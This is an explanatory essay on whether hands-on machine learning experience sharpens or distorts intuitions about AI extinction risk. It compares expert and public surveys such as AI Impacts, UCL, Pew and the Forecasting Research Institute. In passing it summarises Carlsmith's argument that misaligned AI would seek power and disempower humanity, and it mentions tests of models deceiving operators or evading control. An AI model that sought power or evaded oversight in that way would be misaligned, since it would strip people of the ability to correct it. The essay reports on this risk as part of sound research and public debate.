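# Does Hands-On Machine Learning Experience Sharpen or Distort Intuitions About AI Danger?

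## What is being compared when a researcher's intuition is set against a layperson's?

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the chance of such an outcome, range from practically zero to near certainty. People who build machine learning systems (programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a person) also seem to react differently from other people when they first hear the idea. Hands-on experience here means practice in building, training, testing or debugging such systems, rather than using them or reading about them. An intuition is a judgement that seems right before, or apart from, any explicit argument for it. People disagree about whether hands-on experience makes builders' intuitions about danger better or worse.

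Suppose two people hear the same short argument, in the version that the commentary *Defending Alignment* repeats from a paper by Cappelen and colleagues. It has two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The conclusion is that they will destroy humanity. Before examining the premises, an engineer who trains models for a living finds this absurd, while a schoolteacher who has never written code finds it close to obvious that machines smarter than people would be dangerous, since people dominate other animals largely by being smarter.

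Both characters have real counterparts. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award (computing's highest honour) for work behind modern AI, dismissed the existential threat as "preposterously ridiculous". In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares recalls dinners where people concerned about AI brought up AI-assisted terrorists. An elected official replied that he had a far worse fear, of self-improving AI wiping humanity out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares co-wrote a book arguing that this danger is real, and he chose which dinners to describe, so we can't tell from his account how common such officials are.

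### The Moorean shift

The engineer's reaction has a respected precedent in philosophy. G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his two hands. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, gives the general pattern: if some surprising thesis were true, a piece of common sense would be false; the piece of common sense is true; so the thesis is false. Moore was surer that he was looking at a pencil than that any one of the sceptic's assumptions was correct, so he rejected the sceptic's argument without identifying a flaw in its reasoning. A person who makes this Moorean shift rejects a premise because the conclusion is too hard to believe.

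Suppose an engineer puts the chance of extremely powerful AI at 80%, and the chance that such AI, if built, would destroy humanity at 50%. Together these imply a 40% chance that it destroys humanity. But she is sure the real figure is no more than 1%. If she keeps the 80%, she has to lower the 50% to at most 1.25%. She would be lowering it only because she is certain about the conclusion, since she has learned nothing new about how powerful AI would behave.

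The teacher can do the same in the other direction. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun offers the reassuring argument that this technological revolution is no different in kind from earlier ones and that AI is one more set of tools. Combined with the premise that people have kept control of their tools so far, this seems to imply that they will keep control of machines smarter than themselves. The teacher may be unable to fault any step but still find the conclusion incredible, and so decide that one of the steps must be wrong. Both of them can make this shift, so they disagree about whose intuition is better evidence.

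Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give such intuitions. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks when it is reasonable to reject an argument that looks flawless and when it is dogmatic. He defends keeping judgements about particular cases when they conflict with general principles. Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, argues against that policy and against the broader idea that common sense always outweighs philosophy. McPherson's position is more useful for the engineer and the teacher because it includes a test. He argues that confidence alone cannot settle the matter, since wishful thinkers are confident too. He adds four other indicators: whether people without philosophical training accept the surprising thesis, how many other beliefs would have to change, how well each side fits with trusted methods such as perception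 and science, and whether there is a credible debunking explanation, which is an account of why a claim seems well supported that gives reason to doubt the support.

Moore's belief that he has hands does well on nearly all of these. McPherson contrasts it with the belief of someone who raps on a brick, declares it solid, and rejects the physical theory that it is mostly empty space. That person may be as confident as Moore. But physics has the better method, only beliefs about solidity need to change, and the mistake is easy to explain, since people confuse being solid with having no visible holes.

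"AI will not destroy humanity" falls somewhere between the examples of the hand and the brick. It is a much weaker starting point than Moore's, because giving it up would not overturn most of what anyone believes about the world, and plenty of people without technical or philosophical training already doubt it. But the argument for catastrophe has far less experimental support than atomic physics. McPherson stresses that the comparison is always with the particular argument on the other side, and a sense of absurdity may be enough to defeat a weak one. Much then depends on whether the intuition can be debunked by explaining where it came from, and both people's intuitions are open to this. The engineer may have grown used to weak systems or may not want to think that her work is harmful, and the teacher may have been swayed by watching too many films about robots.

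Experts can wrongly dismiss ideas in their own field as absurd. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that on September 11, 1933, Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. However, people retell this story because Rutherford was wrong. They rarely retell cases in which eminent physicists correctly dismissed strange ideas, so the story is weak evidence of how often experts make this mistake.

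Builders also don't share one intuition. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, points out that of the three scientists who received a Turing Award for launching modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the warning. It takes the split as a sign that the field is technically immature. The split is also a problem for anyone, worried or not, who wants to cite "what the builders feel" as a single piece of evidence.

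### Four kinds of contact, three objects of judgement

"Knowing AI" can mean at least four things. Some people build systems, which involves choosing the data, running the training and finding out why the result does not work. Many more use the finished product. A small group tests systems for misbehaviour by setting up situations in which a model could deceive its operators or evade their control and recording what it does. Others study arguments about future systems, which requires no contact with existing ones. Building and testing count as hands-on experience. An engineer who tunes shopping recommendations may have years of it without having read a case for catastrophic risk, while a philosopher may know the case well but never have trained a model. Soares's elected official, who worried about self-improving AI, was a layperson only in the sense that he did not build systems, since he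 had evidently encountered the arguments.

Bengio's own history shows how differently these kinds of contact can affect one person. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he began research in 1986 and that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent, compared with people, that it was difficult to feel a threat. He later read a draft of *Human Compatible*, computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good path. When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its successes impressed him more. He had also spent over two years on a method that might supply the reasoning such systems lacked. His estimate of the time to human-level AI fell from decades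 or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He had known the argument for years, and it persuaded him after he saw a system that made it vivid. This is one man's recollection, written after he had changed his mind, and people tend to remember such changes as neater than they were.

People differ in what they are judging as much as in what they know. The case for AI catastrophe contains separate claims about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will misbehave, and whether the result could be catastrophic. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives one of the fuller versions, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists its premises. Carlsmith's premise about capability is that AI systems will outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy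 and persuasion. The premise about misbehaviour is that some systems with the wrong goals will seek power. The premises about catastrophe are that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers all of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. A commenter under Soares's essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* considers it easier to persuade people that "AI is a huge deal" than that "the AI might want to take our stuff". A Lawfare review of Soares's book leaves open how hard it is to give AI the intended goals and, separately, whether an AI with the wrong goals would manage to overthrow humanity.

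It matters why an engineer finds the idea of extinction from AI absurd. LeCun told Axios in May 2026 that AI tools were still not very good at reasoning and would not reach human level "for quite a while". If that is why extinction sounds ridiculous to him, his intuition about catastrophe is largely a forecast about capability, and is only as good as that forecast. Another engineer might expect very capable systems but trust developers to correct their faults. A third might expect serious faults but trust governments to contain the damage. Her experience of training models gives her no special standing on what governments can contain, and a general or a historian might know more. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Soares and his co-author that he doubted AI would cause extinction, but that his doubt might reflect "a failure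 of imagination".

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

The usual way to find out whose judgement deserves trust is to check its calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance and seven happen, the forecasts are well calibrated. If only four happen, the forecaster was too confident, and if all ten do, not confident enough. A fair verdict takes many more than ten forecasts, because even a forecaster whose 70% was exactly right would see five or fewer of ten independent events happen about 15% of the time.

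Forecasts of human extinction are hard to score, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and survival provides very little evidence about which forecast was better. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared advanced AI with various reference classes, meaning groups of earlier cases that it might resemble. The starting probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes were used and how they were interpreted. If two forecasters held the estimates at opposite ends of this range and humanity survived to 2070, the optimist would have given survival a 99.99% chance and the pessimist about 83%. The outcome would therefore favour the optimist by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, although their estimates of the risk differed more than a thousandfold.

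There is also no earlier record to consult, since, as Bengio notes, people have never dealt with machines more intellectually capable than themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not rely on such numbers, though they grant that by the time concrete evidence exists it may be too late. Their objection applies equally to the engineer's confident estimate of 1% and a worried colleague's estimate of 50%.

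Intuitions about AI danger can still be checked indirectly. Forecasts about capability can be scored within months or years, as can some forecasts about misbehaviour, whenever someone tests a new system. But a good record on those questions may not carry over to forecasts about catastrophe. Dickens (2025), in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good evidence on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports another measure, "intersubjective accuracy", which is how well forecasters predict the views of other participants. It can be scored immediately, but a forecaster could do very well on it in a group that was entirely wrong about AI.

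### Informed, lulled or biased

Three hypotheses compete to explain why a builder's intuition might differ from a layperson's.

The hypothesis most flattering to builders is that experience informs their intuitions. An engineer knows how systems fail, how much human effort goes into an impressive demonstration, and which problems have gone unsolved for years. This knowledge can shape her reaction even if she cannot put it into words. McPherson allows for this, since on his account ordinary reasoners need only be sensitive to the evidence, not able to spell it out. If the hypothesis is right, builders should forecast better than outsiders, especially on matters close to their daily work. However, practice does not train reliable intuition in every field, and much depends on how quickly and clearly people find out about their mistakes.

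Experience may instead make researchers complacent. After years of working with systems too weak to do great harm, they find such harm hard to picture, and they can go on feeling safe after the systems are no longer that weak. Bengio's account of his laboratory years fits this closely. Researchers affected this way should be slow to notice when systems improve, and progress should surprise them more often than it disappoints them.

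Another hypothesis is that the profession biases researchers' judgement through income, reputation, colleagues and the wish to think well of their own work. Bengio writes that it is painful to suspect one has contributed to something destructive, and that people reach for reassuring arguments to avoid the thought. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), by a researcher with ten years in the field, attributes colleagues' silence about extinction mainly to cultural and historical causes, beginning with the hype cycles that had come to nothing by 2012. The pressure can also run the other way. LeCun told Axios that the chief executives of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have a vested interest in talking up the power of their products. The hypothesis predicts that builders' judgements will correlate more closely with their employers and careers than with their technical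 knowledge.

All three could be true of the same person, and a simple difference in intuition between people who build AI and everyone else would not show which ones are. It also would not show that experience had any effect, because people who find the danger absurd may be more willing to take up building AI, in which case the difference existed before they had any experience.

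## What do AI researchers say about catastrophic risk?

Most statements about what AI researchers think of catastrophic risk are based on one series of surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 under its lead researcher, Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with the first. In October 2025 Grace announced that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not seem to have published them. The latest detailed answers therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a paper from November 2026, still uses these answers, comparing them with those of 241 language models.

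### Who answered

AI Impacts counts as an AI researcher anyone who has recently published at a leading venue. Its 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it invited a random half of the people who had published there the year before, and 738 (17%) took part. In 2023 Grace's team added four venues, wrote to everyone whose address it could find (about 20,000 people), and offered $50 for taking part. This time 2,778 people (15%) responded. The 2016 response rate was somewhat higher, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's reply to critics. Widening the pool seems to have made little difference to the results, since the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held much the same opinions as the whole sample.

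Publishing at these venues is only a rough sign of hands-on experience, since a theorist can publish there without ever debugging a large model, and an engineer at a company may train models every day and publish nothing.

### The questions and the answers

Nearly every respondent answered two kinds of question about disaster. One asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good", such as a rapid rise in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

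The other kind asked directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It came in different versions, and each person saw one at random. The general version asked about "future AI advances causing" this outcome, and another version added "within the next 100 years". A third asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it. That version concerns loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Grace and colleagues give these results for 2023:

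| Question | Respondents | Median answer | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extinction or similar from loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents put the chance at 5% or higher. AI Impacts warns against misreading it as 5% of researchers expecting a disaster. Because 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, an engineer who is sure the risk is no more than 1% would be in the minority among them.

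Respondents asked about extinction from loss of control gave a higher median than those asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind, in both 2022 and 2023. Yet loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. People often find a specific scenario more probable than the vaguer one that contains it, and that may have happened here. But the medians exaggerate the difference between the groups. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. The share giving at least 10% was 51% on the loss-of-control question and 47% on the general one.

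Wording had a larger effect on the averages. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the mean answer to the general extinction question was 16.2%. A similar group of researchers gave a mean of 9% for an extremely bad outcome. If anything, the second figure should be higher, since it covers every kind of extremely bad outcome and assumes very powerful AI. It was probably lower because the five-part question made people leave room for good and middling futures, while the extinction question mentioned only the disaster.

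The five-part question also helps to explain why most researchers' estimates are fairly low. LeCun doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe largely because he doubts how capable it will become. Respondents to this question couldn't rely on that reason, because they were told to assume that machines outperform people at everything, but their median estimate was still 5%. So unless respondents didn't take the assumption seriously, the typical one must expect such machines to behave acceptably, or people to contain them if they don't. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave only one of them, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance.

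Researchers disagreed widely, and many were uncertain themselves. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three published survey rounds, but the distribution of answers changed. AI Impacts reports that between 2016 and 2022, the share who put the chance of that outcome at 50% or more rose from 3% to 9%, while the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. In 2023, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. ChatGPT spread that year and two open letters about AI danger were widely publicised, so publicity alone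 does not seem to raise researchers' estimates.

Grace and colleagues summarise two surveys by other teams that suggest less concern. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked authors from the same two conferences about the same five outcomes. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 responded, and their median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers who work on language processing whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the 327 who took part, from a target population of 6,323, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. These answers can't be converted into a probability, because one person may call a 3% chance plausible and another may not. The statement also left out catastrophes that people cause by using AI as a weapon.

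### The dispute over the AI Impacts method

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the questions raise human extinction without giving a mechanism or making clear what the imagined AI could do or when. He also thinks such vague ideas distract from urgent existing problems. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

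Her reply addresses van Erven's complaint about distraction but not the one about vagueness. The survey partly tests the second complaint, because the loss-of-control version of the question names a mechanism, though a broad one, and the people who saw it did not give lower answers. But vagueness about the outcome is a problem, as AI Impacts concedes. Some respondents wrote in disasters other than extinction, and Grace thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. A headline of "a 5% chance of human extinction" therefore overstates what the researchers said.

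Critics also suspect that worried people were more likely to respond. Two organisations that support work on AI risk, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the survey. Self-selection can distort such results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a lightly adapted version of the general extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference between the audience's and researchers' answers to who chose to attend.

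Grace has several answers to the charge of bias. The AI Impacts invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many can have been safety researchers (people whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI). Her best evidence comes from the respondents who had given those impacts little or very little thought. Some of them couldn't remember thinking about the matter at all, yet as a group they had the same median, 5%. Their answers are also close to intuitions, since they had hardly encountered the arguments, and the median person in this group did not find the danger absurd.

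This evidence does not cover the 85% of invited researchers who never answered, so the median could easily be too high. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. If slightly under 49% of nonrespondents did the same, a difference of about nine points, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%. The finding that many researchers see a serious risk is much more robust. For only 10% of all those invited to give an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 10%, only about 5% of nonrespondents could do so, compared with 38% of respondents. The comparisons AI Impacts made between groups do not suggest a gap that wide.

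Another worry is that people who write "5%" may just mean "very unlikely". Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute showed a group of college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace and colleagues allow that something similar might affect AI researchers, though quantitative training may protect them. AI Impacts adds that someone who meant one in a million, but felt obliged to enter a whole number, would presumably write 0 or 1 rather than 5. It also reports that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This is some evidence that lack of thought doesn't inflate the estimates, but people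 may think a lot about a danger because it already worried them.

The researchers' other forecasts give another reason not to rely on the exact figures. In 2023 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do all occupations only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace concludes that the numbers are rough estimates, useful mainly for disproving the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried.

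### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) think that asking researchers for probabilities is the wrong approach, because it treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. Their survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked about concerns instead. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers in an online repository, and they analysed 4,260 completed surveys. They defined an AI researcher more loosely than AI Impacts did, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of respondents said that their job mostly involved AI.

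The two teams also disagree about the UCL survey's response rate. The UCL team reports 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4% and contrasts that with 15% for its own survey. The figures differ because 7,595 people, or 7.6% of those invited, started the UCL survey, but the final data include only 4,260, or about 4%. AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison. That is still only about half of AI Impacts' rate, and the UCL team offered no payment, so its respondents may have been people with more to say.

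The central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the researchers' 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, less than hype or public misunderstanding of AI.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, and had small categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment. Adding all of these to existential risk gives 12%. That is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into several categories and many of these worries fall well short of catastrophe. One respondent in the alignment category, for example, worried about AI making high-stakes decisions without anyone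 knowing whether it was aligned with people's interests. Merging the categories of everyday worries would raise their share too, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of bad or careless use. On any reasonable count, catastrophic risk is the main worry of a small minority.

In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey cannot support that answer, because a person can be concerned about something without it being their main worry. A researcher who puts 5% on extinction in the distant future, and who expects many fake videos before the next election, can honestly name the videos as their main worry. Conversely, someone who thinks extinction has only a 1% chance may still worry about it most, because nothing else would be as bad.

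The AI Impacts respondents show the same pattern. In 2023 Grace's team asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals was seventh when ranked by extreme concern. So researchers whose median estimate for extinction is 5% to 10% still worry more about false information than about such a catastrophe. The two surveys agree more than the dispute between their authors suggests.

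It is still strange that so few people would name a 5% chance of the end of humanity as their main worry. With eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths. The respondents may not have meant literal extinction, or may have placed it too far in the future to worry about now. They may also not be firmly committed to the number, and other answers from 2023 suggest that many aren't. Stuart Russell argues that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. When asked about this argument, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. About 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, while 55% believed that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely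 from misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers seem to acknowledge the risk when asked, but not to think about it much otherwise.

Beliefs about AI's capabilities partly explain which researchers worry about catastrophic risk. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with broadly human-level abilities, is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

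### Slowing down

Researchers are also divided on how fast AI should develop. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the UCL survey a year later, researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely than others to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks overall, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a worry. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

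In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace this work, which is a milder request than an immediate slowdown. Because the signatories were self-selected, their number can't be used to estimate what share of lab employees agree. But their signatures do show that some people who have built such systems fear losing control of them.

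## What does the public say, and where do the two groups differ?

To learn whether builders differ from other people, researchers have to ask both groups the same questions. The largest survey to do this comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between August and October 2024. The adults belong to a panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random, and Pew weighted their answers to match the population. The experts had written papers or given talks for at least one of 21 AI conferences and confirmed that their work related to AI.

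| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
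| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

Experts are far more optimistic about AI overall than the public, but they worry just as much about inaccuracy and bias. People who build AI systems see these faults in their work, so the experts' optimism probably doesn't come from thinking that the systems themselves work well. The two groups differ on how AI will affect jobs and relationships, and on whether they personally will benefit from it.

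The public was less pessimistic than experts on one question about jobs. Only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts. Perhaps fewer laypeople believed that trucks would be able to drive themselves.

The experts also differ from the public in ways unrelated to expertise. Among them, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall share was 56%, which implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the share would have been about 50%, so the larger number of men explains little of the gap with the public. The experts' answers also varied with employer, and McClain and colleagues could not weight them to match the whole profession, because nobody knows its make-up. The conferences also covered business, policy and ethics, so some of these experts may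 never have trained a model.

None of the questions in the table is about extinction. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance can still expect AI to benefit the country, and many of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey saw some risk of an extremely bad outcome. The large gap in optimism that Pew found therefore doesn't show that experts consider extinction much less likely than the public does.

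A smaller comparison comes from the polling company YouGov, which asked Americans in March 2026 how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. According to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of all adults were very or somewhat concerned, as were 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. Those who had worked in the industry were also somewhat more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%), because fewer of them were undecided. Working in the industry is a poor proxy for hands-on machine learning experience, since it includes jobs such as selling phones. But these results show no sign of the threefold difference that Pew found in general optimism.

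Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked practitioners and the public about the nature and effects of AI. They collected responses in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site. After filtering, they had 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Because these people chose to take part, the percentages describe only them. Among the public respondents, 74% strongly believed that AI cannot be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners. The public respondents were also more opposed to companies training AI on copyrighted material without consent (90% compared with 64%).

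### Less powerful, but not more welcome

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar combination when it asked people to forecast AI's progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, the general public and superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute chose prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so many are not builders. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and 157 were economists or staff at policy think tanks. The public group, about 1,000 people in that wave, consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to represent the US population, but that cannot remove an unusual interest in forecasting.

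In Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, participants judged AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Participants also forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The last row below comes from Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10. It gives the median probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

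| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean expected level of impact by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median year for eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance of a major harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public expected slower progress and a smaller impact than the experts, yet fewer of them expected the impact to be good. The difference in expected impact also grew, from 0.68 levels in the summer of 2025 to 0.81 in Wave 8, mainly because the experts raised their forecasts. The groups nearly agreed about the short run. The median member of the public expected AI to manage 3-hour tasks by the end of 2026, at the same 80% success rate, and the median expert expected 3.4-hour tasks.

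The panel found that the public expects slower progress and less impact from AI than experts do. This suggests that lay worry doesn't come mainly from overrating the technology, perhaps because of films, as people who dismiss the worry often suppose. A person can expect a modest technology and still dislike what employers, governments or criminals will do with it, or what it will do to its users. In Wave 8, 39% of the public expected AI to make people worse at difficult decisions, while 36.9% expected it to make them better. Of the experts, 58.3% expected an improvement.

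Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on how capable they assume AI will be. In Wave 9, they estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will occur by 2100 and kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI remains only a capable assistant through 2030, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans by then. Someone who reasons this way but expects slow progress should be less worried about catastrophe than the experts are. The public was indeed less worried about the one concrete danger in the table, a major harm event, which they thought about half as likely as experts did. Laypeople are less enthusiastic about AI overall, but they do not rate every kind of harm as more likely than experts do, so it is misleading to call them simply "more afraid".

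These group figures have limits. The 58% of the public who did not predict a positive effect include people who expected little effect or were unsure. The most frightened laypeople may also be those who expect the strongest AI, even if the public as a whole expects weaker AI than experts do.

A YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025 also found that 61% considered it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 2025). If the same people answered both questions, at least 11% must have accepted both ideas. The two are compatible, since people could destroy themselves with AI that is less intelligent than they are. But some respondents may just have agreed with whatever statement they were shown.

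### The polls of autumn 2026

Several American polls in September 2026 asked directly about AI's danger to humanity. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. On September 18, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though such harm could fall far short of extinction.

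The highest figure came on September 30, when the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

This 73% and the researchers' median of 5% measure different things. The first is a share of people and the second is the probability that the middle researcher assigned to an event, so comparing them doesn't show that the public is far more frightened. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A passenger who believed that a plane had a 1% chance of crashing would be very concerned and would probably refuse to board. Similarly, a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned.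 Quinnipiac's wording also makes it easy to agree, since something that "could potentially threaten" survival may never come close to ending it.

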